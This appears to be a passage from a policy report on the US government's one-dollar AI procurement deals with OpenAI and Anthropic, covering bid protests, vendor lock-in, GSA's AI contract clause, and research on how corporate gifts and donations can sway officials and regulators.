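On 15 August 2025, Ask Sage, a small Virginia business that sells generative AI tools to government, filed protests with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) against the one-dollar OpenAI and Anthropic deals. GAO hears protests from companies that believe an agency has broken the rules in awarding a contract.

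The challenge ran into trouble because of how GSA had made the deals. OpenAI and Anthropic sold through Carahsoft, a reseller with a Federal Supply Schedule contract, rather than winning new contracts. A schedule contract is a catalogue of products at prices GSA has already negotiated. Carahsoft's included products from more than 300 companies, among them Ask Sage. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA had added ChatGPT to the catalogue in June 2024, and for the new deal it only changed the price to a dollar.

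Ask Sage argued that a one-dollar licence for unlimited users was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked locking agencies in, and would hinder future competition. It also said that ChatGPT didn't meet federal security requirements. In the parallel case about Claude, GAO recorded a complaint about export controls instead.

GSA asked GAO to dismiss the case, arguing that GAO may review only the award of contracts and that this was a change to an existing contract. GAO agreed. Ask Sage had itself asked for the one-dollar part of Carahsoft's contract to be terminated, which made it hard to claim that the case was about an award.

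Ask Sage then argued that the one-dollar offer took the contract beyond its original scope. GAO makes an exception for such changes and will review them, because the extra work should have been open to competition. GAO didn't decide whether the offer was such a change, because only an "interested party" can raise the point, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest. Ask Sage supplied products to Carahsoft and wasn't competing for Carahsoft's contract. Ask Sage replied that it sold through the same catalogue as OpenAI and would lose sales, but GAO held that a supplier's lost sales don't count as a direct interest.

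GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025 without ruling on lock-in, pricing or security. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* called the protests the only serious challenges to OneGov. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, accused the government of getting around competition law through "exploitative loopholes".

The decisions leave open whether the deals were lawful, and they show how hard it is to get a ruling. The companies with most reason to object are smaller AI firms, and many sell through resellers, as Ask Sage does. A rival with its own schedule contract might have had a better claim to be heard, but would still have had to argue that a price cut changed the scope of the contract. GAO would not have considered whether the price was likely to make agencies dependent.

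### When the agency regulates the supplier

The rules on voluntary services, buying-in and bid protests apply in the same way whether an agency regulates the supplier or only uses its software, but the rules on gifts to individual officials are different. An executive branch employee may not accept a gift from a company that the employee's agency regulates or does business with, apart from small exceptions such as items worth $20 or less. However, the definition of a gift excludes anything the government obtains under a contract. An official at an agency that was investigating OpenAI could therefore use a ChatGPT subscription that the agency had ordered for its whole staff for a dollar, but could not accept a free personal subscription from the company.

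Some agencies' gift statutes cover gifts to the agency itself from a company it regulates. The law that allows the Federal Communications Commission to accept gifts also requires it to write rules against any gift that would create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. These rules wouldn't cover a one-dollar sale, because it isn't a gift.

The White House's guidance on buying AI separates purchasing from regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memo doesn't govern agencies' rules for AI outside government, or their assessments of a product whose provider is the target of an enforcement action. According to a footnote, it doesn't apply when an agency examines an AI tool for breaches of the law, but does apply when the agency uses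 the same tool to investigate someone else. OMB evidently saw that an agency might do both, but the memo's provisions on scope add no precaution for that case.

This separation has a reasonable defence. Contracting officers know about prices and contract terms, but few could judge whether a purchase might affect an enforcement case. Nearly every large technology company is also supervised by some agency, so a strict ban on buying from supervised companies would leave regulators unable to buy ordinary software. But the separation also means that a regulator can accept a nearly free product from a company it oversees without anyone in the purchasing process having to consider that relationship.

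### Terms that keep an exit open

Contract terms can make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier, even if the law has no rules about who the supplier is. In her March 2026 paper on OneGov, Tillipman proposed that agencies secure such terms before they adopt a product. FedScoop quotes her as saying that this is the time to "build the capacity to walk away".

Her most important proposal is a binding price for the period after the promotion. In the invented example of an agency with 10,000 users, the supplier would have to set the later price before the free year began. The agency could still choose a rival at no extra cost at that point, so the supplier could not charge its premium of up to $1.5 million. The supplier would have less reason to offer a free year, because it could no longer expect to recover the $600,000 that the year cost. But the agency would know what it would pay later,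 and the official who signed the deal would have to show the later bill as well as the saving. The percentage discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer don't give the same protection, because the supplier still sets the list price.

Tillipman also proposes limits on pilots, which would stop a trial from becoming the normal way of working before the agency has decided to buy. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 users took part, leaving would cost the agency $150,000 instead of $1.5 million, and it could still choose a different product for everyone else. But most employees would have to wait for a tool that might help them, and the way a small group of volunteers uses it may not be typical.

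An agency that tracks its dependence would notice, for example, when a team had stopped using the old method or had built its own assistants on the product. Tracking gives managers a chance to act before renewal and figures to bargain with, though it doesn't prevent dependence. It also takes staff time, and the results could easily go unread. It would be most useful if someone outside the team that likes the product had to estimate the cost of leaving.

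Her last proposal would require every OneGov supplier to publish, in a standard format, its terms for the whole life of the product. Agencies could then compare later prices when they choose a free offer, and outsiders could see what the government had agreed to. But suppliers might offer smaller discounts if every other customer could see them. In a market with a few large suppliers, published prices can also help them avoid undercutting one another.

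M-25-22 warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor." It tells them to consider how easily they can move data and connect different products, and to look for signs of future lock-in during product demonstrations. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewal options they use after that date. It does not appear to cover the original terms of the first one-dollar deals, for ChatGPT and Claude, because GSA added those offers to an older contract in August.

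The memo also binds agencies, not suppliers. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform argue that such a memo affects a supplier only if the agency gets the memo's requirements into the contract. That is difficult under the rules for commercial purchases, which encourage agencies to accept the terms other customers get. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate individual contracts when they use AI for important decisions such as writing regulations, though they concede that this would be slower. It would also sacrifice much of what GSA likes about OneGov, which lets agencies get tools quickly on terms someone else has already negotiated.

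Agencies can also depend less on one supplier by using several products. On USAi, GSA's testing platform with models from four companies, staff can learn what different models do well before they get used to one. However, GSA has to maintain the platform, and employees may not get features that a supplier offers only in its own application.

Public Citizen's *New Federal AI Platform Risks Corporate Capture* objects that USAi offers a choice only among very large companies and entrenches them against smaller ones. This objection matters more for regulation than for price. Competition among four suppliers can keep prices down, but a safety rule may affect all four, and if they all oppose it, being able to switch suppliers helps an agency little. Meta's open models are a partial exception, since an agency can run them without Meta's continued help.

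### GSA's AI clause

In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard contract clause that would include many of these protections. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would override any conflicting terms in the supplier's agreements. It would also require suppliers to let agencies export their data, including conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in a form that another system could use to reconstruct them.

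This term addresses lock-in more directly than any other in the draft, because it lets a team take its accumulated work to a rival supplier. It would reduce the invented agency's switching cost, although the agency would still have to pay for training and security checks. Instructions written for one model may also work less well with another. The supplier has to build and maintain the export tools, and will presumably pass some of that cost on to the customer.

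The draft also required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version of a model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn. This would give an agency that depended on the model time to check whether its work still functioned, but both versions would have to run at once.

A provision at the end of the draft weakened both protections by letting an agency and a supplier agree to change the terms on export and on new versions for a particular order. An agency that badly wanted a free offer could therefore give up its right to leave easily. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, expected most agencies to accept the standard terms instead of negotiating. But she thought large companies with government divisions could negotiate around the burdens more easily than small ones.

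Under the clause, suppliers could not train models on government data or use it to inform their sales, strategy or other business decisions. Tillipman warns about "data dust", her term for the traces that employees leave through their prompts and the answers they accept or reject. Together these can show a supplier what an agency is working on and what it may want to buy next. A supplier that cannot use such traces will find it harder to judge how much an agency would pay to avoid switching, although it still needs to know total usage for billing. The same protection would matter a great deal to a regulator whose staff used a company's chatbot while investigating that company. However, suppliers would also lose information that could improve their products, including some that isn't sensitive.

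Tillipman supported the draft's aims, and wrote that the government should insist on exit rights "full stop". But she thought that GSA had gone from protecting the buyer to controlling the product. The draft's ban on proprietary technology that creates dependence on a supplier would dictate how companies build their systems as well as what customers can take with them. The draft also made the contractor responsible for every AI provider it relied on. A small firm selling a document tool built on Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance, with no practical way to check it. If such firms stopped selling to government, agencies would have fewer alternatives and would become more dependent on the remaining suppliers, although the clause was meant to reduce dependence.

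GSA published a revised clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists among the changes a cap on suppliers' liability and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause. Industry was still unhappy, and more than 75 comments arrived over the summer, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose such a rule across government and that a platform provider cannot be responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia was concerned that the clause would place duties on developers of open models who never see government data, and so exclude those models from federal contracts.

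The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objected most strongly to the terms on political bias. Under these terms, the government could test a model against "unbiased AI principles" without telling the supplier how, and end the contract if the model failed. The association said suppliers would raise their prices to cover this risk. The June draft also exempted AI embedded in a "common commercial product", and the association feared that ChatGPT might become common enough to qualify while specialised models from small firms did not.

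GSA's final text addresses several of these complaints. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops most of the language on unbiased principles and caps a supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system at 25% of the affected order. Suppliers need to pass requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the text expressly covers chatbots and general assistants, which should settle the worry about ChatGPT. It also protects information that reveals the government's non-public activities, priorities or methods, a definition close to one Tillipman had suggested. Will mentions no change to the export requirement, which suggests that it survived.

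The clause is now GSA policy but not yet a regulation. GSA released it at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its existing rules before it completes a rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and had to do so from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in an update of its schedule contracts on 6 November, which matters for OneGov because the ChatGPT and Claude offers began under one of those contracts. GSA still has to conduct a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, and it can withdraw the clause in the meantime.

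The final text also gives the government more power over suppliers by letting it test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the model's use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the clause much better than the earlier drafts, but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it still leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". The Association for Competitive Technology had raised a similar fear about the June draft and pointed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Both concerns are about a government using its contracts to put pressure on a company, which is the reverse of capture. The right to suspend a supplier, like a ban from federal contracts, is much less useful if the agency cannot take its data elsewhere.

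## How gifts change the judgement of individual decision-makers

An official who could easily do without a company's product may still treat the company leniently because it has been generous. This effect is called reciprocity. It differs from bribery, in which the official gets money in return for a decision. A gift has no such condition, so the official can keep it and still decide against the giver, but many people feel that they owe something in return.

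In an interview for the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), the economist Klaus Schmidt recalled that his father worked for a chemical company that sold fertiliser and pesticides to farmers. The farmers left the choice of products to buyers from a kind of co-operative, and the company invited these buyers to the Cologne carnival and put them up in a hotel. This was legal and wasn't a direct bribe, but the farmers had to pay for whatever the buyers chose. A regulator is in much the same position as the buyers, because the public bears the consequences of a bad decision.

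Reciprocity is hard to measure in cases like this one because the buyers may have learned something useful about the products in Cologne, or hoped for another invitation. Schmidt and Ulrike Malmendier designed a laboratory experiment that ruled out both explanations.

### The "You Owe Me" experiment

In *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), students played the role of producer, client or decision-maker. In each round, a decision-maker chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payouts, and the client received whatever the chosen lottery paid. The decision-maker earned a fixed 20 tokens for choosing in the client's interest. The producer who made the sale earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing from it.

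Before the decision-maker chose a product, one of the two producers received an extra token and could either keep it or give it up so that the decision-maker got two. Producers had to decide before they saw the lotteries, so a gift could not be a sign of a good product. Players got new, anonymous partners after every round, and neither clients nor producers found out which product the decision-maker had picked. The decision-maker therefore had nothing to gain from rewarding a gift.

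An earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), describes the choices in the most detail. The table shows how often decision-makers chose the product of the producer who could give a gift, compared with a version of the game without gifts.

| Average value of this producer's product | No gifts in the game | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens better than the rival's | 92% | 93% | 56% |
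| Same as the rival's | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 tokens worse | under 10% | 47% | almost never |
| 6 tokens worse | under 10% | 49% | almost never |
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

When the gap was 6 tokens, one product was clearly better. In one such round, the giver's lottery paid 7 or 13 tokens and the rival's paid 12 or 20. No client wanted the worse product, but about half of the decision-makers who had received a gift chose it. In the final data, which cover twice as many choices, Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that a gift raised the giver's chance of being chosen by 29 percentage points on average, and that withholding one lowered it by 15 points.

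A producer with the better product almost always made the sale in the game without gifts, but only about half the time when it kept the token instead of giving it. So a firm that could give a gift but doesn't may be worse off than if nobody gave.

In another version of the experiment, there was no client and decision-makers bought the product for themselves. In the 2012 data, fewer than 5% of them accepted a much worse product from a producer who had given them a gift. In the published estimates, the average difference between the two versions was smaller, at about 10 percentage points, and could be due to chance. For the worst products, however, it was about 34 points. People repaid gifts in both versions, but they were much less willing to make a large sacrifice to do so when the money was their own.

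Malmendier and Schmidt explain the results with a simple model. At first, the decision-maker cares equally about the earnings of the client and of both producers. An unexpected gift creates a bond, which multiplies the weight on the giver's earnings by a number k that varies from person to person. Suppose the giver's product is worth Δ tokens less to the client. Choosing it gives the giver 16 tokens that would have gone to the rival, and costs the client Δ. The decision-maker chooses it if

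16k > 16 + Δ, which is the same as k > 1 + Δ/16.

For a decision-maker to choose the giver's product when it is 2 tokens worse for the client, the weight they put on the giver must rise by 12.5%. It must rise by 37.5% when the product is 6 tokens worse, and double when it is 16 tokens worse. The published estimates fit this pattern. A gift raised the giver's chances of being chosen by 37 percentage points when the product was 2 tokens worse and by 27 points when it was 6 tokens worse. In some extra rounds the product was 16 tokens worse, and there the gift didn't help the giver.

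### Obvious motives and larger gifts

The decision-makers recognized that the producer wanted to influence them. On a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 6 (no agreement), their average answer to that statement was 1.42 in the 2012 data. Most didn't think that the producer was being nice, and producers openly admitted that they wanted to influence the decision. About 62% of decision-makers said that the gifts had strongly influenced them. When paid to estimate how often they had picked the client's preferred product, they said 64%, which was almost exactly right.

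This is a problem for theories in which people repay kindness because they believe it is sincere. It also casts doubt on the idea that knowing what a gift is for protects officials from its influence. The decision-makers' one blind spot was thinking that other people had done worse than they had.

Tripling the size of the gift seemed to weaken its effect. Decision-makers chose the giver's product in 50% of rounds instead of 68%, a drop of 18 points, though the drop was 13 points in the published data. The statistical evidence for a difference is weak, but the larger gift did not work better in either set of figures.

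One explanation is that people expected the larger gift. Producers gave it 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the small one, and in the model only a gift that exceeds expectations strengthens the bond. By that measure the two gifts were close, however. A decision-maker who expected the average would have been pleasantly surprised by 0.57 tokens with the small gift and 0.47 with the large one. The other explanation seems at least as likely to me as a matter of ordinary psychology: 

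a large gift looks more like an attempt to buy a decision, and some people resist it. Only 42% of decision-makers admitted being influenced by the large gift.

Large gifts can still influence the people who receive them. Malmendier and Schmidt also describe a field experiment by the economist Armin Falk, in which a charity sent letters to 10,000 potential donors. Enclosing a small gift raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and enclosing a large one raised it by 75%.

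Other versions of the game changed what the client knew or did. Telling the client about the gift and the decision-maker's choice reduced the gift's average effect by about 7 points, though this reduction could be due to chance. When the client hired the decision-maker, the effect fell to about 9 points, too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because hiring created a bond with the client too. In another version, clients could offer the decision-maker a share of their profits. When they chose not to, the gift had a larger effect than in the original game.

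The experiment is good evidence that gifts cause favouritism, because the researchers controlled who could give and what everyone knew. But the players were students who earned about €12.50 in an hour and had no professional reputation to protect or superior to answer to.

### Doctors and drug companies

Doctors have far more at stake, and they also choose on behalf of someone else. Drug companies give them meals, travel, fees and free samples, and US companies must report such payments publicly. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked the reports for 2013 to the prescriptions of 725,169 people who prescribed under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. About 47% had received something. Among doctors who received payments, the median for the year was only $138, although a few large payments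 raised the mean to $1,750. Doctors who received more tended to have higher prescribing costs.

This pattern doesn't show that the payments changed anything. A sales representative with a limited lunch budget will spend it on doctors who treat many suitable patients, so heavy prescribers would get more lunches even if lunches had no effect.

Tracking how doctors' prescribing changes gives a better idea of the effect of payments than comparing doctors in a single year. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, a 2021 study of 102,590 doctors, matched those who received payments for this type of insulin in 2016 with similar doctors who did not. In 2017, the paid doctors averaged about 58 more insurance claims for the insulin than the others, and about $22,000 more in costs. But from 2016 to 2017, their claims grew by only 2.4 more than the others' claims,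 and their costs by about $1,200 more.

Most of the difference therefore existed before 2017. The payments may still have caused some of that earlier difference, since a lunch in January 2016 could have raised prescriptions for the rest of that year. But attributing all 58 claims to the payments would probably exaggerate their effect a great deal. The smaller figure is more credible, though it may also be too high, because companies may have paid doctors whose insulin prescribing they expected to grow.

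Sales visits pose a similar problem. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 review, found a link between contact with industry and prescribing that was more frequent, more expensive or of lower quality in 15 of 19 studies. In one of these studies, by Sondergaard and colleagues, the odds that a general practitioner would favour the promoted drug more than doubled after a representative's first visit, rose by another half after the second and hardly changed after the third. The researchers warned that representatives may have picked practices that were likely to adopt the drug anyway.

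Doctors also tend to underestimate how much gifts influence them. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, another 2017 review, describes doctors who went on an expenses-paid trip to a company symposium. Their prescribing of two of the company's drugs roughly tripled, yet they insisted the trip had made no difference. In a survey that Malmendier and Schmidt cite, 39% of medical residents thought gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought they affected other doctors'. The students in Munich judged themselves much more accurately, perhaps because they had no professional self-image to defend.

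The type of gift seems to matter. The review that describes the symposium also covers doctors' requests to add a drug to a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs its doctors normally use. Making such a request is closer to rule-making than writing a single prescription is. Doctors who had taken money to attend symposia or do research made more requests for the company's drugs, but the review found no significant link between requests and industry-paid lunches or dinners. A free lunch may change a doctor's routine choices without leading the doctor to argue for a change of policy.

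Free drug samples are more like free software than free lunches are. A sample lets the doctor try the product and starts a patient on a treatment that someone will later have to pay for. Samples are therefore poor evidence about reciprocity, because a doctor who keeps prescribing the drug may be grateful, used to it, or impressed by how well it works. The 2017 review of 19 studies grouped samples with meals as "free gifts", and only three of the six studies in its statistical analysis covered either.

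Most research on doctors has the same problem. Companies usually give doctors information along with the gift, so a doctor who prescribes more after a sales lunch may have learned about a useful drug. The medical studies show that industry contact probably changes some decisions, but the evidence that gratitude is part of the reason comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

### Votes on FDA advisory committees

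The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs. The experts vote on a particular company's product, and some have financial ties to that company or its competitors. Their votes are the nearest well-studied equivalent to a regulator's judgement of a donor.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members with ties to both the company and its competitors, which was not statistically significant, and 4.97 for members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone.

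If a member with no ties votes for the company 60% of the time, these ratios imply that a similar member with ties only to the company would do so about 69% of the time, and one with ties to both the company and its competitors about 64%. A member who also sat on the company's advisory board would do so about 88% of the time.

The result suggests but doesn't prove that ties to rivals partly cancel out, because the estimates of 1.49 and 1.16 are fairly close and a non-significant result doesn't rule out some bias. It's unclear from the votes whether the ties influenced them, since a company will naturally invite experts who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board. These ties are also mostly jobs and investments, which give a member a stronger reason than gratitude to want the company to do well.

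Later research has not settled whether financial conflicts change how committee members vote. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their financial ties did. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review with searches up to November 2024, found only 18 studies that measured how common such conflicts were or what effect they had.

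Even if individual votes are biased, the committee's decision may not change. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes an earlier study in which Cooper and Golec compared committees' recommendations with investors' expectations. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because investors who expected conflicted members to favour a drug would not have been surprised when they did.

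The approval rates are also hard to interpret. Committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval in 80% of cases, compared with 69% for committees without conflicts. The FDA approved 90% of the drugs in the first group and 71% in the second. The drugs in the first group may have been better, or the FDA may have followed biased advice. Gaffney points out that the comparison doesn't show whether the FDA approved the same drugs that the committees recommended.

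### What carries over to AI

In the laboratory experiments, the decision-makers received the gifts personally, but a one-dollar ChatGPT licence benefits an agency's budget, and the employees who use it may not know what it cost. They may like OpenAI because the product is good, but would probably like it just as much if the agency had paid full price. The officials who negotiated the deal or can take credit for the savings are more likely to feel indebted. None of the studies of doctors or students tested that kind of benefit.

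There is little research on money that reaches decision-makers through an organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. In 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. In 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The study measured how common these ties were but leaves open whether they changed any votes, and it does not cover donations to public institutions.

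Doctors who accept lunches also write the prescriptions, so the evidence on them has little bearing on employees who use a free chatbot but make no decisions about its maker. It is more relevant to legislators and judges who accept cheap tools, and to officials who both receive access to a model and assess it. But testers may see access as a requirement of their job rather than a favour. If so, the experiment suggests that they would feel little gratitude for it, and might treat a developer more harshly for refusing it.

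Gifts from rival firms may cancel out, depending on the decision. Malmendier and Schmidt let only one producer give a gift in each round because they thought two gifts might neutralise each other, and Pham-Kanter's results also suggest this. An official choosing between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all offered for a dollar or less, has no obvious reason to feel more indebted to one supplier than to the others. The same applies to an official investigating one company whose competitors would be happy to see it punished.

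Gifts from different companies don't offset each other when all four companies oppose a safety rule that binds them all. An official who feels goodwill towards each then has four reasons to be lenient. This can't be tested with the FDA studies, because the committees voted on one company's drug at a time. The finding about ties to several firms is therefore reassuring only about favouritism between AI companies, not towards the industry as a whole.

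Competition also changes what officials expect. After GSA publicly encouraged other companies to follow OpenAI's lead, a nominal price was no longer very surprising. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, an expected gift earns less goodwill, and a company that could give but refuses loses goodwill. AI companies might then keep giving mainly to avoid looking ungenerous. A small company that can't afford to give probably wouldn't be blamed, since the students punished producers who had kept a token they could have passed on. But it could still lose business to a rival that gave.

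Gifts matter most when the choice is close, and this is the finding most likely to hold for AI. When the two lotteries had the same average value, a gift raised the giver's share of choices from 42% to 85%. Regulators make many decisions that have no clearly right answer, such as which complaint to investigate first or how long a company should have to fix a problem. A slight preference for a familiar company could affect these decisions without anyone noticing, whereas an official who dropped a strong case against a donor would have to explain it to colleagues and perhaps to a court.

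Timing makes the effect harder to predict. The students received their tokens moments before they chose, while an agency may adopt a chatbot a year or more before anyone proposes a rule that affects its maker. Gratitude for the discount could easily fade by then. Daily use might sustain it, but would also make the tool feel like ordinary office equipment, and few people feel indebted to the companies that make such equipment.

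## Donations to public institutions and donations offered in place of rules

A gift can affect regulation even when no official feels grateful. A company can fund an organisation that later comments on a proposed rule, so the regulator hears the company's view from a source that seems independent. A company can also give voluntarily, on its own terms, what a rule might otherwise have required.

### Corporate giving and committee seats

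Many large American companies give to charity through foundations, which must list their grants in public tax returns. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) used these returns to test whether companies favour the charities of politicians who matter to them. The researchers collected data on the grants that 324 foundations made between 1998 and 2014. The average foundation gave almost $6 million a year to about 125 organisations.

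A politician can benefit from a company's grant to a charity without receiving any of the money, for example by taking credit with voters for a new youth centre. In 2010 Walmart's foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after the congressman Joe Baca, who sat on the House Financial Services Committee. Walmart was fighting the card companies over their fees at the time.

One small grant is not enough to show a pattern, so Bertrand and colleagues looked at giving across companies and House members. Companies must disclose the issues they lobby on, and each issue falls under one or more congressional committees. For every company and House member, they counted how many of the company's main issues the member's committees covered. This count changed when the member joined or left a committee, or when the company's priorities shifted. They then checked whether the company's giving to charities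 in the member's district changed with it.

The researchers followed the same company and district over time, which addresses the most obvious innocent explanation. Bank of America has many employees in New York and gives to charities there, and New York's representatives often want seats on the financial services committee. Giving and committee seats would therefore go together even if the bank ignored politics, but that pattern would be the same every year, whoever held the seats. The researchers also allowed for changes in a district's general importance and in each company's total giving.

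Companies still gave more to charities in a member's district when the member's committee seats covered more issues relevant to them. A 1% rise in the number of these issues went with a 0.04% rise in charitable giving and a 0.64% rise in campaign contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC). Both kinds of giving fell in a departing member's last term and recovered as the successor gained seniority.

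Bertrand and colleagues used the two figures to estimate how much corporate giving is political. Suppose that a share s of it is, and that this share responds to committee seats as strongly as PAC money does, while the rest doesn't respond at all. Total giving then responds by s × 0.637, which must equal the 0.040 they observed:

s = 0.040 / 0.637 = 0.063.

By this estimate, about 6.3% of corporate giving is political (95% confidence interval: 2.7% to 10.4%). That share of the $18 billion that US companies gave in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what PACs gave candidates in a year.

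The estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of spending equally. If it raised the value of PAC money twice as much, the political share would double to 12.6%. The dollar figure also assumes that gifts made outside foundations, which are hard to trace and make up most of the $18 billion, are as political as foundation grants. They could easily be more political, because a company with something to hide would avoid giving through a foundation that publishes its grants.

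Even so, well over 80% of corporate giving appears to have no political purpose. The study also measures only what companies gave, not whether they got anything in return.

### Charities that comment on the donor's rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a later study by the same economists and Brad Hackinen, came closer to measuring the return. A US agency that proposes a rule must normally invite public comments, consider them and publish its reasons with the final version. The study matched foundation grants to comments submitted between 2003 and 2016. Its data cover 892 large companies and about 11,000 non-profit organisations that had received a corporate grant and commented at least once.

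A given company and non-profit commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of all possible combinations of company, non-profit and year. The chance was 76% higher, or roughly 0.31%, when the company had donated to the non-profit that year or the year before, after adjusting for how often that particular pair commented together. In the strictest version of the analysis, the increase was 46%. Donations made in the year after a comment showed no such link in that version, so companies seem to have given before the comments rather than as a reward for them.

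These chances are small, but a company may fund hundreds of organisations. For about 10% of the average company's comments, at least one non-profit it had recently funded also commented on the same rule.

The evidence that donations change what non-profits write is weaker, and a donation seems to have more effect on whether a non-profit comments than on what it says. Bertrand and colleagues compared the mix of words in each pair of comments and found that a recent donation made the two more similar by about 5% or 6% of a standard deviation. When they followed the same pair over time, the result was significant only at the 10% level. Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the researchers also compared how negative the comments were. Non-profits were no more likely than others to use their donors' vocabulary to contradict them, but their tone didn't move closer to the donors'.

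The researchers then looked at the agency's published discussion of the final rule. When a non-profit recently funded by a company had commented, the discussion was 16% of a standard deviation closer to that company's comment, relative to other companies' comments on the same rule. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33% more often in these cases. The results did not change after controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency.

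This is the closest either study comes to showing an effect on regulation, but it doesn't prove that the rules changed. The researchers couldn't compare comments with the legal text because the two are written too differently, and an agency has to discuss even the arguments it rejects. Companies may also recruit allies for the rules they care about most and put more work into their own comments on those rules. That extra work would attract the agency's attention whether or not the allies helped. When the researchers included agencies that seldom name anyone, the citation effect was much smaller and sometimes not significant.

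Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. The first is that some non-profits may change their position for money. They cite a New York Times report about the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, which had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch sent the state's utility regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulator cited the comments in a ruling that cut energy-efficiency goals by 90%.

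The other explanation is that companies give to groups that already agree with them and so help those groups make their case. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing and credit. The next year both objected to a mortgage rule that they thought would require large down payments. The institute had good reasons of its own to object, since its members' clients had the most trouble coming up with a down payment. But a regulator that doesn't know about the grant can still be misled, because if a company funds only the groups that agree with it, support for its position will look broader than it is.

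Such support doesn't always work. When AT&T wanted to buy its rival T-Mobile, non-profits that its foundation had funded, including a homeless shelter in Louisiana, wrote to the Federal Communications Commission in favour of the merger without mentioning the money. AT&T dropped the deal in 2011 after the Justice Department sued to block it.

Two of the study's findings suggest that the pattern could appear in AI. Donors and non-profits were more likely to comment together on rules that drew a lot of attention, and in industries dominated by a few companies. But agencies with Republican appointees seemed less responsive to comments from donors' allies, and companies used them less under Republican presidents. The average results may therefore overstate the effect under the Trump administration.

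Both studies cover cash grants, which can pay an organisation's staff and so give it much more reason to support the donor than a free chatbot does. Meta's $1 million for the British AI fellowship is closer to those grants, because it went to the Alan Turing Institute, which also advises on AI policy. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) classes charitable giving among the more opaque ways in which companies gain influence. But Meta announced its gift, which removes much of that problem, because anyone who reads the institute's views on open models can take the money into account.

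### Foundations attached to agencies

Companies can also pay for work inside a public agency. Congress has created charitable foundations that support the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gives public health advice. These foundations accept private money for the agencies' projects, which lets the agencies do work that Congress hasn't funded. In principle, the foundations also keep donors at a distance from the scientists.

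That separation failed in an NIH trial of whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease. The trial was expected to cost about $100 million, and five alcohol companies had pledged roughly two-thirds of that through the NIH's foundation. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that scientists and NIH officials had courted the industry for the money, although NIH policy forbids staff to solicit donations.

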